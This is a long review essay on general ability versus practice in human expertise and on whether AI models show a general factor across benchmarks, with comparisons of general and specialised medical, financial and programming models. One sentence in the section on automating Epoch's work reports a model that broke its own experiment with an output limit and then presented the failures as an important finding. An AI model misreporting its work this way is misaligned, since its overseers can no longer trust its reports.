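Chess gives the theory some support. Hambrick and colleagues describe a 2016 meta-analysis by Burgoyne and colleagues, which covered 19 studies and found an average correlation of 0.22 between cognitive abilities and chess skill, or about 5% of the variance. Measures of chess-specific knowledge correlate much more strongly with skill, at 0.68 in one study. The correlation between chess skill and fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, was 0.33 among unranked players but only 0.10 among ranked ones.

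The drop from 0.33 to 0.10 may not mean that practice takes over from ability, because nearly all the ranked players were adults and nearly all the unranked players were young. The researchers also measured skill differently, using official ratings for ranked players and chess tests for unranked ones. Range restriction could also contribute if few people of low ability become ranked players. Kell and Wai (2019) note in *Right-Tail Range Restriction* that researchers have often used it to explain why ability and skill seem unrelated among experts.

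Masunaga and Horn (2001) avoided some of these problems by giving 263 Go players, from beginners to professionals, the same test of choosing good moves in positions they had never seen. Fluid intelligence correlated with their scores at 0.21 among beginners, 0.33 among intermediate players, 0.27 among experts and 0.18 among professionals. These differences are well within chance, although there were only 20 professionals. Tests of reasoning and memory that used Go positions predicted move choice better, with an average correlation of 0.46.

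The same players' official ranks had almost no relationship with fluid intelligence, which is odd because rank and the move test correlated at 0.71. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that a skilled player can steer a real game towards familiar positions, whereas the test kept presenting new ones. If that is right, Go experts need general reasoning mainly in unfamiliar positions.

Pianists' sight-reading is a clearer case in which practice matters most but general ability still helps. When Meinz and Hambrick (2010) asked pianists to play unfamiliar music from the page, deliberate practice explained 45% of the variance in performance. Working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, explained another 7.4%. Pianists need it to remember the next few notes while playing the current ones, and its benefit didn't differ significantly with how much they had practised. A study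 of 155 poker players had a similar result. Poker knowledge explained about 36% of the variance in skill and working memory another 7%, with no sign that either changed the effect of the other.

Geological mapping is one of the exceptions. *A Test of the Circumvention-of-Limits Hypothesis in Scientific Problem Solving* (Hambrick, Libarkin and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which 67 people, from students to professional geologists, mapped underground rock structures in the mountains of Montana. People with better spatial ability drew better maps if they knew little geology, but spatial ability made little difference among those who knew a lot. An expert may recognise the type of structure from a few outcrops, while a novice has to picture how the layers of rock fold and tilt out of sight. Knowledge seems to substitute for ability here, though the study is small and concerns spatial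 ability, not general ability as a whole.

### Does practice in one field help in another?

Psychologists call it far transfer when practice in one field improves performance in a distant one. If experts mainly store patterns from their own field, far transfer should be rare. Chess players score higher than non-players on cognitive tests, but this is weak evidence of far transfer on its own, because clever people may be more likely to take up chess or to stay with it.

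Experiments that teach people a new skill are more informative. In *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet pooled 24 studies of chess lessons. Children who took the lessons gained about a third of a standard deviation more on school and cognitive tests than children who did not. But in most of the studies, the other children got no new activity in place of chess, so extra attention or novelty could explain the gain. In a later English trial that randomly assigned 100 primary schools to have chess lessons or carry on as usual, Jerrim and colleagues found no effect on mathematics a year after the lessons ended.

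In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet compared the research on chess, music and working-memory training. In all three, the apparent benefits shrank towards zero when the comparison group also did something engaging. Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016) similarly found that working-memory training made people better at memory tasks like the ones they had practised, but not at reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Music is the most disputed case. Bigand and Tillmann argued in 2022 that a small benefit remains in Sala and Gobet's data on music lessons.

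*How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each additional year of education raises IQ scores by one to five points. Some of the data came from changes in the school-leaving age, which forced many pupils to stay longer whatever their ability. School covers many subjects over many years, which might explain why it raises scores when chess lessons do not. It also teaches skills that intelligence tests draw on directly, such as vocabulary and arithmetic, so part of the gain may not be far transfer.

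### Do the very best specialise later?

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth et al., December 2025), a review in *Science*, challenges the idea that early, concentrated practice leads to elite performance. It covers 34,839 international top performers, including athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and composers. Two of its four authors, Hambrick and Macnamara, had already criticised the deliberate practice theory.

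The review compares the very best adults with people just below them. World-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and improved more slowly at first. On average, they had also played two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Nobel laureates had worked in more fields than winners of national science awards and had progressed more slowly early on. The differences in breadth were moderate, at 0.51 standard deviations for athletes, 0.58 for scientists and 0.39 for composers.

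The evidence for chess is weaker. Players who had reached the world's top three averaged 48 rating points more at their peak than players who had reached only fourth to tenth place, but 62 points fewer at age 14. The comparison covers only 24 players, and 62 points is a small gap on a scale that, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, runs from about 1,000 for beginners to about 2,850 for Magnus Carlsen.

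Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations. People who try several fields may be more likely to find one that suits them. A late start may protect them from injury, burnout and being stuck in something they no longer enjoy. Or varied experience may make them better at learning, which is the only one of the three that would be a form of transfer.

The review also reports that top performers in youth and adulthood are "nearly 90%" different people. Of the athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as adults, and 28% of the international adults had done so as juniors. The review calculates the overlap as a share of everyone who reached that level at either age, which gives 13%. This measure makes even a strong predictor look weak when the two groups differ in size. In one of its comparisons, the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult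 earners are 99% different people. If every one of those children had become a top earner, the groups would still have been 80% different.

Early success is still a very good sign of adult success. Junior internationals were 49 times as likely as other young athletes to become senior internationals, by the authors' own estimate. They are a minority of the adult elite because they make up less than 1% of young athletes. The 2014 essay *Why the tails come apart* explains why, even when one thing predicts another well, the people with the highest scores on the first are seldom the very best at the second.

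### How selection can reverse a correlation

The claim that early performance is negatively related to adult performance among the very best drew a different criticism within days. The researcher Michel Nivard, quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025) on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection". The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made the same objection. *How to rise to the very top?*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, illustrated it with short NBA players, who do well because they had to be exceptionally skilled to get into the league, not because being short helps.

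This effect can be strong enough to turn a positive correlation negative. Suppose early and adult performance correlate at +0.3 among everyone who takes up a sport, and both follow a bell curve. If each score is measured in standard deviations from the average, and only people whose two scores add up to more than 2 are selected, about 11% qualify. An athlete who scored −0.3 as a child then needs an adult score above 2.3, while one who scored 2.5 as a child needs only an adult score above −0.5. Within the selected group, a low early score therefore tends to go with a high adult one.

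The correlation can be worked out from how much the sum and the difference of the two scores vary:

correlation = (variance of sum − variance of difference) / (variance of sum + variance of difference)

Among everyone, the sum has a variance of 2.6 and the difference has a variance of 1.4, so the correlation is (2.6 − 1.4) / (2.6 + 1.4) = +0.3. Choosing only people with high sums cuts the variance of the sum to about 0.45. The variance of the difference stays at 1.4, because the sum and the difference are independent in this example. The correlation therefore falls to (0.45 − 1.4) / (0.45 + 1.4), or about −0.5, even though nobody's development has changed.

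This reversal requires selection on both scores. If researchers in the same example chose the top 11% on adult performance alone, the correlation would fall to about +0.13 but stay positive. The dispute therefore depends on how people entered the elite samples. Güllich and colleagues define their athletes by adult results, which supports their case, but early results can still affect who enters the sample. Academies and sponsors support young stars, who may then reach national level with less ability than unsupported athletes would need. A scientist's early fame could likewise make a Nobel nomination more likely.

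*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint on selection bias in research on expertise, adds simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics. It finds that selection can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of a predictor, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. Selection can also create false trade-offs. If early practice and breadth both help, a person who reached the top with little of one probably had a lot of the other. The two would then look like alternatives among the elite even if they were unrelated among everyone else. This could partly explain the review's finding that breadth, less specialised practice and slow early progress go together.

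Güllich and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these critics. In their article, they do reject two related explanations, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones), arguing that neither would produce a negative relationship. This is a fair argument against simple range restriction, as the +0.13 in the example shows, but it doesn't address selection on both early and adult performance.

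The critics have shown that the negative relationship could be an artefact, but they have not shown that breadth is useless. To find out, researchers would have to follow a large group of children from the start and include those who drop out. In any case, for most people, meaning young people and adults below the highest level, more practice in a field goes with better performance in it. The review finds that practice in other fields has a negligible or negative association with that performance.

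### Where practice counts most

Practice has the largest effect when the task stays the same, since patterns learned earlier remain useful. Macnamara's team sorted activities by how predictable their surroundings are. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. These results fit Ackerman's distinction between consistent and changing tasks better than the job data did.

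Learners also need to find out quickly whether they were right. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that it is reliable only when the environment is regular and people have had enough practice with good feedback. A chess player with a bad plan loses within hours, while a political expert who predicts the fall of a government may wait years for an answer and can then blame bad luck. This may partly explain why Tetlock's experts did so poorly in their own specialties.

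Skills of perception and movement also depend heavily on practice, because understanding how to do something is not enough. Kopiez and Lee (2008) tested 52 piano students and found that sight-reading skill correlated at about 0.50 with trill speed and at only 0.12 with scores on a reasoning test. Trill speed may be partly inborn, but people can't acquire it by reasoning.

Finally, some knowledge is impossible to work out from general principles. Scrabble players have to memorise which words the official list allows, and wine merchants have to learn that Chablis is made from Chardonnay. General ability still helps people learn such facts. In *Bright People Know More About Wine*, Krolo and Bates (2026) gave 525 people a wine test and a short intelligence test. Those with higher ability knew more about wine, even after allowing for whether they worked with it. The advantage was larger among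 people with professional experience, so ability and exposure complemented each other.

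## Do AI systems have a general ability like the one measured in people?

AI models that do well on one test usually do well on others, and the pattern is at least as strong as it is in people. Many psychologists take this pattern in people as a sign of general ability, but in AI it could also arise because models differ in age, size and training far more than people do, and because developers work on many fields at once. How far the human evidence on ability and practice applies to AI depends on which of these causes matters most.

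### How researchers extract a general factor

Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and proposed that one general ability explains this. To look for the same pattern in AI, researchers start with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They convert each score into standard deviations above or below the test's average, so that all tests count equally, and calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.

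A computer then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component. When all the tests correlate with one another about equally, its share of the variance is:

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

If every pair of tests in a set of five has the same correlation, the first principal component accounts for 20% of the variance when that correlation is 0, 60% when it is 0.5 and 90% when it is 0.88. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). Factor analysis is a closely related method meant to separate what the tests have in common from what is peculiar to each one, including measurement error. To decide how many factors are real, researchers often run the same procedure on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger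 than chance would produce.

Finding a large first factor doesn't show what causes it. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate without any single ability behind them if each test draws on many small mental processes and the tests share some of them. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right for people.

### One factor, two or three?

In two early analyses of language models, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors, which they described as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a single factor. More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh's *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Krakauer used major releases from six developers, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the data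 behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One factor with 66% of the variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One factor with 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | One component with about half, and a borderline second one |

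Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Krakauer's five tests cover general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics, whereas Epoch AI's also include computer use, video and games. Epoch AI filled many gaps in its table with estimates from similar models, which may also have affected its result.

Epoch AI has also calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of models on two benchmarks rather than their scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Some pairs of benchmarks shared as few as five models, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough.

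A much bigger sample gives even higher correlations. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, compared the scores of 4,272 models in 56 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers fields from law to abstract algebra. The median correlation between subjects was 0.916, and the lowest was 0.489. But about 98% of the models were fine-tuned or merged variants of a small number of base models, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independently trained models would.

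### What is left after the first factor

Epoch AI's second component separates models good at agentic work, such as operating a computer, from those good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all versions of Claude, and those at the other end were all from OpenAI, so the component is called "Claudiness". It is barely larger than chance would produce, but it matches Anthropic's well-known emphasis on agentic coding.

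Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the remaining correlations. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, as did school arithmetic with programming. Most of the other pairs correlated negatively, which Krakauer interprets as trade-offs hidden beneath the general factor. These negative correlations are mostly a mathematical result of removing the shared component. Once it is removed, a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others, so five tests will have an average correlation of about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

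Results also depend on which tests are included. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six creative domains, including storytelling, and found that one creativity factor explained 81.5% of the variance. The factor remained after controlling for fluid intelligence. This is some evidence for a creative ability separate from reasoning, but controlling for one measure of reasoning does not remove other things that make a model generally better, such as its size or knowledge.

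### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The index does not come from a principal component. Instead, Epoch AI fits this formula to all the scores it has:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Every model has one capability value, which becomes its index score. Every benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which is how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. For a benchmark with a hypothetical slope of 0.1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A model 10 points higher should score 73%, and one 20 points higher should score 88%.

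The formula can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap. If one model was tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, its two scores help estimate how much harder the new one is. That estimate makes it possible to compare models that were tested on only one of the two. The index now uses 41 benchmarks. An earlier version had 1,123 scores for 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A model needs at least four scores to get an index value.

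Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its general index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The mathematics and software versions use only the relevant benchmarks from the general index, while the cybersecurity version adds many others. All three use the same scale as the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general score of 160.

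The separate versions can rank models differently. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. Astra's six-point gap between fields is notable because, when the index began, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR.

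The index's formula gives each model a single ability score, so the index is not independent evidence for a general ability. Epoch AI found, however, that this score reproduces most benchmark scores well. The median correlation between individual benchmarks and the index is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46, even though each benchmark helps determine the index.

### Models from different years

If a psychologist gave reading, arithmetic and running tests to children aged four to sixteen, the scores would correlate strongly because older children do better on all three. Samples of AI models can also span a wide range of ages. The models with a METR result, for example, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI warns that models so far apart in time will rank in nearly the same order on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks.

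Krakauer's figures allow an estimate of how large the effect could be. Release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variance in scores on the five tests. If two tests had nothing in common except that newer models do better on both, and date explained 60% of the variance in each, they would correlate at 0.6. By the formula above, the first component of five such tests would explain 68% of the variance, more than is typical for people.

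Krakauer then removed the linear effect of release date from every score. The average correlation between tests was still 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. The general improvement in newer models therefore explains only part of the correlation, at least in this sample of 19.

Models from the same month also differ in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large public leaderboard of open models and concluded that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for the number of weights. Kearns's statistical model, which separates size from capability and lacks the dominant factor, fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis. It also predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size.

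If larger networks learn every subject better, size is one of the causes of general capability rather than a rival explanation. But developers usually also train larger models on more data and spend more money on them, so we can't tell from a correlation with size which of these matters.

Krakauer also claims that the general factor is breaking up as models specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. However, the later group has only four models, which Krakauer concedes is too few to confirm a second factor. The best models by then also scored close to full marks on some of these tests, which leaves little variation except noise.

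### One ability, or many improved together?

Two companies might each train a model in law, chemistry and programming. If one has a much larger budget and buys more data in all three fields, its model will be better at all three, even if training in law does nothing for chemistry. Comparing models from many such companies would produce a strong general factor that reflected only how much each company had spent.

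The most serious objection to treating the factor as an ability is that benchmark scores would look much the same if models had many unrelated abilities that developers improved separately. Controlling for release date doesn't answer this objection. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability because customers want a model that can do everything. In its "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so anything that raises it helps on all of them.

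Some evidence suggests that AI systems' abilities improve together because developers train for each of them, not because the systems have a general ability. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training exercises for particular industries, which they would have little reason to do if general training were enough. Epoch AI considers both points weak, since training on these exercises might also improve performance elsewhere.

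The early period of rapid progress in language models provides some evidence for a general ability. Training on ordinary web text was enough to beat specialised systems at many language tasks, even though developers had not worked on each task separately. AlphaGo, by contrast, was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. The breadth of current models probably comes from both general ability and separate work on each field, and the contribution of separate work may have grown as developers have added more field-specific training.

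In the deep world, a high index score would be a reason to expect good performance even in a field that developers had ignored, while in the contingent world the index would predict performance well only in popular fields. Epoch AI suggests testing which world is closer to the truth with an unusual benchmark that no model has trained on, but outsiders rarely know what was in the training data. A more direct test is to train a model in one field and test it in another.

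### What factor analysis can miss

The ADeLe Team, who promote a different way of measuring AI, argue that factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable over time and psychologists have spent decades assembling a diverse set of tests. Neither is true of AI. An ability that nearly every model has, or nearly every model lacks, explains none of the differences between them, so no factor will appear for it. For example, almost all current models can write grammatical English, so an analysis of them would miss that ability even though it is essential to most of what they do.

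The team thinks these problems explain why different analyses have found one, two or three factors. Benchmark choice can also introduce selection bias, like that in studies of elite performers, because tests on which the best models do badly get the most attention.

Benchmarks may not measure what their names suggest. One team compared the abilities 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with the abilities their questions require. Nine scored 0% for validity, and the best, a science benchmark called SciBench, scored 40%. These ratings depend on the team's own list of abilities, so a different list might produce higher scores.

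The team also criticises the Epoch Capabilities Index because each score depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the data, so the scale can move. For example, Lee's figures of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 had risen to 169 and 166 by late October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. These changes are small compared with the gap between old and new models, but they are as large as the gaps between leading ones.

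The ADeLe method uses a fixed list of 18 abilities, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences. It rates how much of each ability a question demands, estimates how much of each a model has, and compares the two to predict the model's chance of answering correctly. Accuracy was measured as the probability that a question the model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. On kinds of task the method had not seen, accuracy ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 across 15 models, the newest from about the start of 2025. This is useful evidence that a profile of abilities can predict performance on new tasks, although the abilities on the list may still have a common cause.

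The team goes too far in calling it inconsistent to say that models have only one to three abilities and also that their performance is uneven. A factor that explains 75% of the variance leaves 25% unexplained, so two models with the same general capability would still differ by more than half a standard deviation, on average, on any one test. Among the leading models, whose general scores are close together, this unexplained variance could account for most of the differences on a particular task.

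### Two models with nearly the same score

Epoch AI, for example, tests models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart describe, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. Graders used the standards they apply to human colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

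*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needed judgement. In one experiment, Astra set an output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The two developers' next models roughly tie at the top of the general index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. An employer relying on the index would have had no reason to prefer either model. Neither met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

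Some of the gap could be luck, given how few tasks there were in October, and all the work came from one research organisation. GDPx is a broader test, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first but calls it bad at software engineering. So the Epoch AI result doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 is better in general, but it does mean that two models can tie on the index and still differ greatly in a particular job.

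Hong and colleagues also point out that benchmark tasks tend to be easy to grade. A general factor extracted from them may therefore be a poor measure of ability in open-ended work, where the models did worst.

### Where the human comparison breaks down

People have broadly similar brains and limited time. Someone who practises the violin for 10,000 hours has less time for chess or chemistry, so practice alone should tend to make people good at some things and worse at others. Human scores across different tests still correlate positively, which makes the general factor more impressive. An AI developer faces a similar trade-off only while its computing budget is fixed. With a larger budget, it can add training in law, chemistry and programming at once, so positive correlations between fields are much less surprising in AI.

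Models also vary in ways people do not. Those in Xie and colleagues' sample had between 1 billion and 238 billion weights. An unusually wide range strengthens a correlation, just as a restricted range weakens it. So the fact that one factor explains 75% or 90% of the variance in models, compared with 40–60% in people, doesn't show that AI ability is more general than human ability.

Another difference is that developers know the main benchmarks and try to improve their models' scores on them, whereas people rarely raise children to do well on a particular set of intelligence tests. The index is probably closer to an average of final exam results than to an IQ score, and Ilić and Gignac similarly proposed calling their factor "artificial general achievement". A model's index score includes the effects of its training in each field. The military studies could compare ability with experience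 because they measured the two separately. Using the index instead of the ability test would count some of the training twice.

Finally, a person's score on one test is informative partly because human abilities tend to come in familiar combinations. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly keep track of which boxes they have already opened. Models combine strengths and weaknesses less predictably. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as often at the level of a human expert, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

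Haznitrama and colleagues tested this with a game in which the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid needlessly reopening a box. People struggled mainly to remember their earlier moves, and scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of them. The models always had the full record, yet several scored near zero on the hardest picture version. Across this and two other tests, only two of the ten models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did worse on the same versions that people did worse on. The other eight models' scores were either unrelated to people's scores or negatively related to them. Only 11 people played the box game, and newer models may have different weaknesses.

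## Where do general models beat models specialised for a field?

General models have overtaken specialised ones in several fields since 2023, often within months of the specialised model's release. Developers had trained some of the overtaken systems for one field. Others were specialised products that may have had no field training, so their defeats mean something different.

### Finance, medicine and programming contests

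In March 2023, the financial data company Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion weights. Just over half of its roughly 700 billion training tokens came from financial documents. Later that year, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best general model. GPT-4 did better at judging the sentiment of financial news, sorting headlines and answering questions about company reports. BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people, places and organisations.

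Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning a general model on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Microsoft researchers then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without any fine-tuning, using a method called Medprompt. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes its three parts: choosing relevant worked examples for each question, having the model write out its reasoning, and combining the model's answers from several runs with the options in different orders. The worked examples came from medical practice questions, so GPT-4 did get some extra medical data, but in its prompt rather than its weights.

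*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published by OpenAI in February 2025, compares a model specialised for programming with a later general one. OpenAI made the specialised model, o1-ioi, by training the general model o1 further on programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Its researchers also designed a contest strategy by hand, in which the system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, tested and grouped them, and chose up to 50 to submit. o1-ioi scored 213 points. The later general model, o3, scored about 396 with the same limit on submissions and no hand-designed strategy, enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program to check a faster one. OpenAI attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning, which probably included a lot of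 programming, since a computer can check the answers.

### The *Nature Medicine* study

All those models are now obsolete. In the most disputed recent comparison, researchers at NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin tested general models against two specialised products for doctors. One, OpenEvidence, is a free, ad-funded search engine that answers clinical questions from medical journals. The other, UpToDate Expert AI, comes from Wolters Kluwer, the publisher of the medical reference UpToDate.

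Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, reported a first version that used only public benchmarks. *Nature Medicine* published the final version on 12 June 2026, with newer general models and three tests:

- 500 exam questions from MedQA
- 500 items from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI developed, with a list of marking criteria for each
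- 100 queries that NYU clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during their work

Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the real queries without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. For comparison, the researchers added Google's AI Overview, the summary above ordinary search results. The benchmark scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the clinicians' ratings come from the *Peer Review File* that the journal published with the study.

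| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models scored higher on all three tests. On MedQA, Claude answered only three more questions correctly than OpenEvidence, but on HealthBench the gap was at least 14 points.

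The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although their scores were within a point of each other about nine times in ten. But all 12 ranked the general models above the clinical products overall, so the ranking is more reliable than any single rating. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful advice or made things up. With only 100 queries, the study could easily have missed a difference in rare but serious errors.

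Presentation accounts for some of the gap. OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity. If its overall score is a simple average of the four qualities, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1–3% for the general models. If raters gave every refusal the lowest mark, UpToDate's average on the queries it did answer would be about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini. Refusals still serve doctors poorly, but they are weak evidence that a system lacks medical knowledge.

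### The reviewers' objections

One of the journal's reviewers argued that the first version had "fundamental flaws". OpenAI had developed HealthBench, an OpenAI model was the only grader, and another OpenAI model was among the top scorers. The researchers responded by using three graders from different companies, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, but these were also the three general models that the study was testing. The researchers agreed that the clinicians' ratings should be the main evidence and HealthBench only supplementary.

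The reviewers also suspected that the general models had seen the public benchmarks in training. This could have inflated their scores on MedQA and HealthBench, but not on NYU's private queries, where they also did better.

Another objection was that the researchers sent questions to the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, but typed them into the clinical products' websites by hand. A website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. The researchers answered that they had no choice because they had no API access to the clinical products. That is fair, but the websites could still have affected the results.

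The dates of the tests also matter. The researchers gave the exam and HealthBench questions to the clinical products between September and November 2025, but to the general models in February 2026, so the general models had three to five months' more development behind them. The researchers tested every system on the real queries in February, which is another reason to give that test the most weight.

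### The companies respond

Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. The company alleged that the researchers had asked for API access to build a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, stood by the study and said the team had disclosed its interests as required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that others could not reproduce it. The researchers had released their scoring guide and some sample queries, but not the full set of 100.

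Outside experts reacted more calmly to the results. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that large general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones. She also thought the clinicians' ratings would favour general models because those models write more fluently. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases.

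The company has been inconsistent about benchmarks. It complained that HealthBench had marked down one of its answers for lacking a particular email header, but Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that a year earlier it had advertised a perfect score on the US medical licensing exam. In September 2026 it announced a new model, Darwin, that answered all 660 questions in its MedQA test correctly. According to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7% in the company's tests. They missed only two to six questions, so MedQA can no longer distinguish between the leading systems. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports that Darwin also led on three harder benchmarks, again by the company's figures.

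### Two studies with the opposite result

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 doctors compared pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. On accuracy, OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, won 25 percentage points more of its comparisons than it lost. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won and lost about equally often, while GPT-5.5 lost 21 percentage points more than it won. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

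None of the researchers works for OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and about 1% completed it. The questions came from OpenEvidence users, and NYU's had come from users of a GPT model. Each kind of system therefore did better on questions from people who had chosen to use it. In *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), Oermann says the NYU queries were short and the OpenEvidence ones were far longer.

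The choice of questions can't fully explain the different results, because Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14 points for accuracy, although it had lost badly on HealthBench in the NYU study. The two studies used different versions of most systems and graded answers differently. NYU had AI models apply a checklist, while Feng's team asked specialists which answer was better.

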